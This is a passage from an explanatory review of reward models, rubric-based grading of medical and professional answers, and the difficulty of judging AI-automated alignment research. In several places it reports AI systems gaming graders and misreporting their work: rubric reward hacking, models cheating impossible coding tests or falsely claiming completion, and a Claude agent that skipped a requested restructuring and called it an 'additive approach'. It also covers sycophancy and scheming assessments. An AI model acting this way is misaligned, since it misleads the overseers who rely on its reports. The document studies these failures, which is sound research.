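| Story | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
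|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Story B gets the highest score, although 60% of readers prefer story A to both B and C. It's debatable whether this is a flaw, since B is nobody's last choice. But A would have won if C had not been in the data, so the result depends on which other stories the developer happened to include.

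Readers can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If A's 60 supporters pretend to like B least, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins. Few people would do this when rating bedtime stories, but an organised group might when the subject is politics.

The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of related answers and changes during training.

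Some direct evidence also suggests that reward models do worse where tastes differ. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how many out of ten readers would choose each answer in 150 pairs. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the request had a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 when several answers could be right. The test was small and used three people's guesses to represent the wider public's preferences.

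One response is to show the disagreement in the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a reward model that returns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that some hidden difference, perhaps in taste, affects the ratings. For the story app, a wide range could be a reason to ask readers which style they want.

### A reward model for each reader

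If the app knew which of its 100 readers liked which style, it wouldn't have to choose. Giving A to the 55 and B to the 45 yields 55 units more than giving everyone B, and 450 more than giving everyone A. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a way to do this without fitting a whole new reward model for every person:

reward for reader h = w1f1 + w2f2 + … + wdfd

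The features f describe an answer and are the same for everyone, while each reader has their own weights w. Developers first learn the features from many raters' comparisons, each labelled with the rater's anonymous number. For a new reader, they fit only the weights, which takes just a few comparisons and doesn't require the reader to explain their tastes.

Suppose one feature measures humour and another measures lyrical language. Story A scores 2 for humour and 0 for lyricism, while story B scores 0 for humour and 2 for lyricism. For a reader who gives humour a weight of 0.8 and lyricism a weight of 0.2, the weighted total is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 77% chance that this reader picks A. A reader with the opposite weights would have the same chance of picking B.

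Barreto and colleagues report that their method either clearly beat the alternatives or did as well with a simpler design, depending on how much the raters disagreed. One test used artificial raters whose preferences came from features supplied with an existing dataset. Real readers may be less consistent, and their preferences can change with their mood.

Personal scores can also bring back flattery. In the experiments on advice, people gave higher ratings to replies that told them they were right, and a personal reward model would learn to score such replies higher for the users who reward them most. The simulated therapy chatbot had to infer from background descriptions which 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, but a personal reward model would have that information in its weights.

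Tailoring responses to a person's tastes carries little danger when they ask for a story, because a reader who always gets the happy endings they like hasn't been misled about anything. The danger is greater when they ask whether their own poem is good enough to publish. A developer could weight matters of taste, such as humour and length, differently for each person, while weighting accuracy and candour the same for everyone. But the features being weighted are learned in training and have no labels, so the developer would first have to work out which ones reward praise.

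## Medical answers and professional work graded by experts

Readers can judge a bedtime story by whether they enjoyed it, but a patient may be reassured by a wrong answer about chest pain, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge medical answers. Experts are scarce, though, and training needs many judgements. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical training runs of 300 steps, with 64 requests per step and eight answers to each request, which makes 153,600 answers to grade in each run.

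Some developers therefore now ask experts to write down in advance what a good answer to a particular request should include and avoid, instead of asking them to choose the better of two answers. The expert writes this rubric once, and an AI grader can then apply it to any number of answers. Rubrics are also useful where a program can check the final result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is correct.

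### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of medical answers, in 2025. It contains 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each criterion has a description and a positive or negative number of points, and a grader marks whether the answer meets it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34, called consensus criteria, recur across conversations. One of these is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

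The points reflect the judgement of the people who set them. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test based on clinical guidelines, criticises HealthBench for giving no clear reason for weighting one point above another and no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle. An answer earns 7 points for explaining when to get an X-ray, 5 for recommending rest and 8 for listing warning signs that need urgent care. It loses 6 if it recommends an unsafe dose of painkillers. The score is the points earned, minus any penalty, divided by the total of the positive points. An answer that covers the X-ray and rest but gives an unsafe dose gets

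(7 + 5 − 6) / (7 + 5 + 8) = 0.30

Adding one sentence about warning signs earns the other 8 points:

(7 + 5 + 8 − 6) / 20 = 0.70

Correcting the dose instead would have raised the score only to 0.60. The extra sentence may well help the patient, but the answer now has a respectable score and still recommends an unsafe dose.

HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade answers one criterion at a time. OpenAI tested this grader by comparing its verdicts with 60,896 grades that physicians had given to 29,511 answers. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the grader matches the physicians' "met" and "not met" verdicts. Perfect agreement scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 at best. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's method to grade Google's AI-written medical summaries, repeated the test on a sample of 6,200 physician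 grades and got 0.707.

The result is repeatable, but it still allows for many grading errors. It also covers only the 34 consensus criteria. In the study of Google's summaries, 85% of the criteria were each specific to a single conversation, and the grader may do better or worse on those.

### From a test to a training reward

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. They collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had GPT-4o write seven or eight criteria for each. No physician wrote the criteria, so any expert knowledge came from the reference answers. They trained Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o-mini to grade its answers.

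The researchers tried two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the grader checked each criterion separately and a program calculated a weighted average. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the grader read the whole list and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on scores from a grader given either no rubric or only the reference answer.

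Implicit aggregation worked best. In relative terms, the model trained with it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than the model trained without a rubric. Its lead over training with a reference answer was small. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer is concise, did worse because it missed what each question required.

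In a second experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. This let them compare AI-written criteria with those that clinicians had written:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Scores without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Scores based on a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
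| Clinicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| AI-written criteria, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The clinicians' criteria did no better than criteria an AI derived from a reference answer. An expert may therefore contribute about as much by answering the question well as by writing the rubric. But AI-written rubrics can contain mistakes that an expert would probably notice. One published chemistry question is about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and its rubric gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility.

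Grader models of every size were more accurate at choosing between a good medical answer and a deliberately damaged version when they had a rubric, and small models improved most. This supports the main argument for rubrics, that a grader with a specific fact to look for has less reason to rely on length or a confident tone.

The training results are less certain because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both during training and in the main evaluation. A model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored higher in both.

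### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Some of the same researchers later tested for this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then regraded the answers against the same rubrics.

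In about 10% of its verdicts on medical answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini accepted a criterion that the panel rejected. Training made such mistakes much more common among the criteria that the model newly satisfied according to its grader, which the researchers checked every 25 steps. The three panel models unanimously rejected 39% of these criteria at first and 65% by the end of training. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

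The graders mistakenly accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied claims as stated, or gave credit for addressing the right topic without making the right claim. For example, if a criterion asks for a drug's dose and duration, a grader might pass an answer that gives only the dose. The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

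The panel can also be wrong, but it is accurate enough to show that GPT-4o-mini was too generous. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, the members' macro-F1 scores were between 0.79 and 0.81. The researchers describe this as within the range of agreement among human experts.

HealthBench scores agreed with the panel's judgments. When the model was trained with the weaker grader, its score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, a typical sign of overoptimisation. With the stronger grader, the score rose for longer and barely fell. Training with a weaker grader can therefore produce real gains early on, even though the later gains aren't real.

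Developers who can't afford a panel might use another signal to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. It was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. But this signal depends on the rubric, so it can't measure anything the rubric leaves out.

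### Errors that nobody listed

A stronger grader solved only part of the problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of requests, but without the rubric it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

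AI models made both sets of judgements, and their instructions may have skewed the second. The judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a sensible medical standard, but it works against models that have learned to write more.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what rubrics reward. In the rubrics they examined, 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding something. HealthBench was less lopsided, at 76% and 23%. Experts can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every false statement it might contain. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the AI-written pitfalls made no difference to the HealthBench score, perhaps because the pitfalls didn't match the mistakes the model was likely to make.

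Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this weakness by planting errors in medical answers. They had OpenAI's o3 answer HealthBench questions, then had another model, which couldn't see the rubric, insert a single error of one of 13 types and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

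The most common result was a tie between the original and the damaged version. Counting ties as half, the original won only 59.9% of the time, while a useless rubric would give 50%. On HealthBench Professional, a later set based on clinicians' own chats with AI, the figure was close to 50%. Its rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in the HealthBench sample, so they cover fewer facts that an error could change. In one example, an instruction with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe version.

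The rubrics often covered wrong treatments and failures to send someone to a doctor, because their writers could anticipate those mistakes. They rarely caught a wrong dose or numerical threshold, although the clinicians all agreed that such errors could change care. Ties were still the most common result with other AI graders, so the main problem seems to be the criteria.

Planted errors may differ from the errors models make on their own, and nobody had checked whether o3's original answers already contained errors. But planting a known error avoids relying on an AI's opinion of which answer is better.

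More specific criteria help only when they name the fact that is wrong. In another test by Farrow and colleagues, rubrics with detailed facts often separated correct answers from plausible false ones. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria, the share of ties on the hardest cases rose from under 4% to 39%.

### The price of adding points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the decline in trained models to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by collecting easier points, like the one for the added sentence about warning signs in the ankle example.

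Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics. Its HealthBench score on criteria written for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria, which were kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case.

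The researchers could see the incentive before training began by editing the starting model's answers and recalculating the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant medical item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about 1 point, so the drop from deleting the advice was no larger than noise.

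To test the explanation, they kept the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. Their method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. It also adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

| Training reward | Consensus criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
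| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In the ankle example, a developer might put rest, warning signs and a safe dose in one group and the X-ray in another. The added sentence would then earn no credit unless the answer also gave a safe dose.

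Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the loss, so the weighted sum seems to be part of the cause. It can't be the whole cause, because even ProRubric stayed well below the starting model on the consensus criteria. Rubrics also leave out important faults, according to Mahmoud and colleagues, which could explain some of the rest. ProRubric's cancelling conditions cover some of those faults.

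Asking the grader for one score for the whole list worked as well as ProRubric here, which agrees with the earlier success of implicit aggregation. Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone wasn't the cause. A stronger KL penalty restored the consensus score only by preventing the model from learning. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same medical dataset scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria, higher than any of these rewards, and gave the best HealthBench score. But it also lowered results on multiple-choice tests of medicine and science by more than 5 points each.

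DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an AI model, graded these comparisons. Two AI judges without rubrics also preferred the starting model's medical answers, one about two-thirds of the time and the other nearly always. But both strongly preferred the rubric-trained model's writing. The researchers can't yet explain why, but suggest that models trained on writing may work new material into a text instead of appending it.

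### Other repairs

Some remedies change the list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes criteria at random during training, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the model's mistakes, while *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training begins. *MetaRubric*'s approach should help most with faults that become common only after a model learns to exploit the original rubric.

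Farrow and colleagues added their 13 types of error to the rubric. The grader then caught about 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments, but it had the advantage of a list of the kinds of error to look for. It also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

A grader also searched for evidence on individual claims. In 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, it picked out the planted error as a claim to check 88.7% of the time. It found the error unsupported in 87.5% of those cases, or about 78% of all pairs. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, but a training reward with many false alarms could teach a model to avoid making useful claims.

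Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a grader to look up evidence when comparing long answers. They tested it on pairs of medical answers written by a model, one with a relevant document and one without. They counted the answer written with the document as better, and no expert checked that choice. The grader picked the answer counted as better 91% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o with search tools. Unlike GPT-4o, the grader had been trained on pairs made the same way.

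Rubrics are easier to protect when a program or a close reading of the code can catch the worst failures first. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model to write small web applications. An application gets no reward if its format or code is invalid, and 0.1 if it would fail when run. A working application scores between 0.2 and 1.0, depending on which requirements it meets, so extra features can't make up for a crash.

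Their system also traces a failure to the lines of code that probably caused it, and penalises those lines more heavily when the application scores below average. After this training, the pass rate on one test rose by 14.4 percentage points to 41.25%, and the score on another rose by 4.5 points to 76.2. An AI still judges many of the requirements by reading the code. Such a clear first stage would be harder to find for medical answers, because they can't crash as an application can.

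### Professionals comparing finished work

In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, graders again judge which piece of work is better. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supply 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work from their own jobs. A typical task would take an expert about seven hours and might require a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. Other experts reviewed each task, usually about five times.

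For 220 of the tasks, people from the same occupation compared an AI model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work rated as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. These results are from 2025, and developers have since released much newer models, including those that Mahmoud and colleagues used as graders.

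This design can catch faults that nobody thought to put in a rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often didn't supply files promised in their responses. More than half of the PDFs from GPT-5 contained stray black squares. Instructing GPT-5 to carefully check its work removed the squares and, along with other improvements, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

Style can have more influence in a direct comparison, though. Claude stood out for layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Graders may have been right to care about both, since a client has to read the slides as well as trust the figures. But someone with an hour to judge seven hours of work can't redo every calculation, and a mistake in a formula is harder to see than bad formatting. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, since Grok's responses sometimes included its name and other models had recognisable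 writing styles.

The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained an AI grader to imitate their choices, and it agreed with them 66% of the time. That is close to the human rate, but it isn't enough for training, because the earlier experiments show that a model can learn to produce the work that the grader misjudges. OpenAI still recommends human experts for the test and doesn't offer automatic grading for every task.

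Experts could hardly replace that grader in training. The main evaluation used nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks, or nearly 2,000 hours of expert time per model. At one hour per answer, about 77 people would need a full working year to grade the 153,600 answers in the medical training run.

GDPval also covers only part of professional work. It gives the model all the relevant information at the start and allows one attempt. In real jobs, people often have to find out what a client wants, use specialised software and revise their work after talking to colleagues. When OpenAI removed some of the background information from the tasks, the models did worse.

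### Patients and clients

None of these studies tracked what happened to patients or clients after they received an answer or a piece of work. Farrow and colleagues asked clinicians whether an error could change treatment. The clinicians' answers are closer to an outcome than a rubric score is, but they are still predictions. *Does the Citation Matter?* studied medical summaries of a kind that Google shows to the public, but used GPT-4.1 to grade them against a rubric.

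Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how much time and money a professional might save by trying a model first and redoing the work if the result isn't good enough. The estimates come from scenarios, not from observing people at work. The saving would disappear if the professional approved a file without noticing a mistake that a client later found.

A firm could check expert grades of professional work fairly easily by recording which documents clients accepted, which they sent back and which later needed correcting, then seeing whether the graders had preferred the successful ones. Medical outcomes would be harder to attribute to an answer, because patients may ignore the advice, ask a doctor or recover anyway. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups access to models with different rubric scores and compare how often people sought the right care, but they would first need to rule out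 dangerous errors that the scores had missed.

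## Research work that raters misjudge

In some research, experts may share a mistaken view for years, with no right answer to check it against. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, think this could happen in alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended. By contrast, a client eventually finds out whether a spreadsheet works, and a doctor will usually recognise a hundredfold overdose.

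A leading proposal is to give more and more of this research to AI agents, with each generation of models helping to check the next. The agents would help produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming, they could produce a reassuring assessment that is badly wrong, and developers might release the next model before anyone noticed.

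### What the argument rests on

The argument begins with the claim that alignment research includes important fuzzy tasks. A developer can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would. Researchers instead have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the model they plan to release. They also have to combine many such results into one estimate.

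Suppose researchers start with a 50% estimate that a model is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the results are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers reveal nothing. The probability of scheming is then

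0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051

That is about 50 times higher, even if every paper states its uncertainty correctly. This first premise describes work that alignment researchers already do, so it needs little outside evidence.

The second premise is that people's judgement on some of these tasks is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues support it mainly by analogy with the history of science. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The example shows that capable experts can share a mistake, but not how often alignment researchers do.

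Existing measurements of how reviewers judge AI research cover how often reviewers disagree, but not how often most of them make the same mistake. The AI conference NeurIPS ran an experiment in 2014 and again in 2021, each time having two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

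The third premise is that training on approval shifts the remaining errors toward the kinds reviewers miss. Suppose 20% of an agent's drafts contain an obvious error and another 10% a subtle one, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. Subtle errors then make up 80% of the errors that pass review, up from a third before review. Rewarding the approved drafts teaches the agent to write more like them.

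Experiments in other fields support this premise. The medical model trained with a weak grader increasingly earned credit for criteria its answers didn't meet. But that grader was a small AI model, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment with expert researchers as raters. Bowkis and colleagues also cite company tests that give models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Such cases are easy to detect because whoever sets an impossible task knows that any claimed success is false.

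Human scientists also need reviewers' approval, so their errors go through a similar filter. Bowkis and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger for AI agents, and give further reasons why agents' errors may be harder to find. Agents may make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and they can produce more papers than people have time to read. Eventually they may use arguments that people can't follow. These predictions are plausible, but most still lack direct evidence.

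The last premise is that nobody can safely learn from a failed deployment. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effects in the body. Companies can later judge commercial work by its profits, and they can judge ideas for making models more capable by benchmark scores. The equivalent for alignment would be to release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training.

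This premise is based on reasoning about what a catastrophe would be like. It doesn't cover smaller failures such as the sycophantic GPT-4o, which OpenAI learned from within days. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on today's models at low risk, but warn that the methods may not work on models more capable than people.

### Can researchers avoid the fuzzy parts?

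Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that models from several companies became better aligned during 2025. His main evidence is automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. He calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. He concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of the year. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for didn't benefit from reasoning, so their methods had nothing to improve.

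Leike doesn't think this has to prevent AI from automating alignment research, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas. For example, when a weaker model supervises a stronger one, they can calculate how much of the stronger model's potential the training recovers. Elsewhere they could write a rubric and keep revising it until it is hard to exploit. He also argues that developers need only a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, so they don't have to align a superintelligence directly. Experts can still understand such a model's work, because it is in their own field.

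Leike suggests several ways to compensate if models lack research taste, meaning a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Developers could train the models on examples of good taste, let them try many things and filter the findings, or ask them to replicate the most interesting results many times.

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, replied in the comments that fuzzy judgement is needed throughout the research process. An agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Checking them all is impractical, and Leike's remedies depend on researchers knowing which ones to check. Pfau adds that science corrects itself partly because independent groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may not. He also expects agents' judgement to become less reliable as they take on work that has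 no human examples, because training will then depend more on people's preferences.

Repeating an experiment many times would expose chance results and some coding errors, but copies of the same model may make the same questionable choice each time. Leike says that taste takes up only a very small fraction of his team's research time, but that doesn't make it unimportant, since a researcher can choose the wrong dataset in a minute and lose a month's work.

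### What current agents do

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often left to work alone on long, difficult projects. They regularly skipped the harder parts and reported that they had finished. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it. It added new functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It called this an "additive approach". When he asked whether it had done the restructuring, it admitted that it hadn't.

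Greenblatt had other copies of the AI review the work. This helped, but misleading write-ups often fooled the reviewers. A run in which an agent cheated could achieve less than one without cheating and still look better to them. A reward based on such reviews would encourage cheating.

He suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks caused this behaviour, though he is judging from outside Anthropic. He estimates that tailored instructions and reviews solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. He gave a 70% chance that the problems would shrink greatly within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree. This is one person's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less.

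Kirgis and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They took one research question from each of two papers that were still unpublished, so an AI agent couldn't find the answers online. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data differs from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper.

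The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments, and researchers stepped in only to fix one software bug. The resulting papers still scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' early ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals, found none that worked and concluded that none could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". In both cases, a few poor judgements spoiled a lot of competent engineering, as one would expect from Pfau's argument.

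AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults during the project. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, though usually more mildly than the authors did, and it listed serious faults among minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A reliable AI reviewer could supply a training reward for research, but this experiment can't show whether this one was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

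Unlike Greenblatt, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped their more exciting claims when the results contradicted those claims. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The newer model, the instructions or the tasks could explain the difference from Greenblatt's experience.

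When the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw similar failures. But the study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They had also already answered the questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. The study's leaders disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The results support the claim that agents struggle with fuzzy research judgements, but the graders spotted the faults easily, so the study doesn't demonstrate the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

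### Giving raters an AI critic

If raters miss errors, another AI might point them out. OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Raters who saw AI-written critiques found more flaws and gave answers lower ratings. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but raters also found a greater number of serious ones.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a later OpenAI study, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI critics to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than paid contractors but also invented some. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

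*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied what an assistant should show raters, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, each labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority view of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

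Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the raters also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. But as raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the assistants that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

The newest results are less encouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions with known answers, including some about deceptive models and unsafe plans. Without help, the most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, close to the 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to trust could have reached 78.0%. The researchers then tried two kinds of help:

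| Help for raters | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the AI was wrong, without help | Accuracy where the AI was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers with reasons, from Sonnet | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split into parts, with suggestions from Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Both kinds of help left overall accuracy almost unchanged, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. They often missed the correct answer even when it was among Sonnet's three suggestions. On one test of deception, when Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong, raters who picked a suggestion chose the correct one only 11% of the time. Choosing between the human and AI answers based on their confidence didn't help on average either.

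These are comparisons between groups, and Shi and colleagues caution that they don't prove the help caused the change. If it did, that would be a serious problem for training, because a rater who follows the assistant's mistakes will also reward them in the model, especially if the assistant and the model learned from similar data.

AI assistance can work better when the criteria are clear. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied court rulings against people who haven't responded to a claim. Assisted reviewers generally did better than unassisted people or the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. They checked each ruling against separate requirements, a more clearly defined task than judging whether a research finding matters.

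*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a feasibility study suggesting that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence but also influence which problems human supervisors notice. Testing such critics is difficult without an answer key. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tries to provide a substitute by collecting critiques of arguments and rating them by hand. Its main rater, Emery Cooper, rechecked her ratings where they differed most from those of the strongest AI raters. This may have corrected some of her mistakes, but it also gave AI judgement some influence over the final ratings. The paper acknowledges that the ratings remain partly subjective.

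### Splitting the work into checkable parts

Several proposals break a task into parts that people can judge more easily. In AI debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides until the disagreement comes down to a single point, which a person decides. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to using this approach for safety assessments.

Splitting a question into parts will still leave some parts fuzzy. Deciding whether a model is scheming, for example, might depend on how relevant an experiment on another model is, and experts may disagree about that too. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is unclear how often this is true in alignment research.

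Judgments of the separate parts also have to be combined. In the example of the ten papers, reviewers could judge each one correctly and still arrive at 0.1% instead of 5%, because the shared theory affects all of them. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods don't handle such connections satisfactorily. They suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which would be scored on how well a second agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People would have less to read, but a condensed version could preserve a mistake that runs through all the originals.

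Splitting tasks has had mixed results in practice. Greenblatt found that smaller tasks usually kept agents focused and made them more likely to finish. Shi and colleagues split tasks for raters, as in the second row of the table, and let the AI fill in the parts it was confident about. On one set of factual questions, it filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own. Hiding the AI's answers until raters have given theirs might preserve more independent judgement, but it would take raters longer.

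### Training on easier tasks

Developers could also train agents on tasks that people can judge reliably and hope that good judgement carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design a new experiment to find out whether a model is honest. The two tasks seem related, and learning the first might teach the agent what influences a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn only to predict their flawed results.

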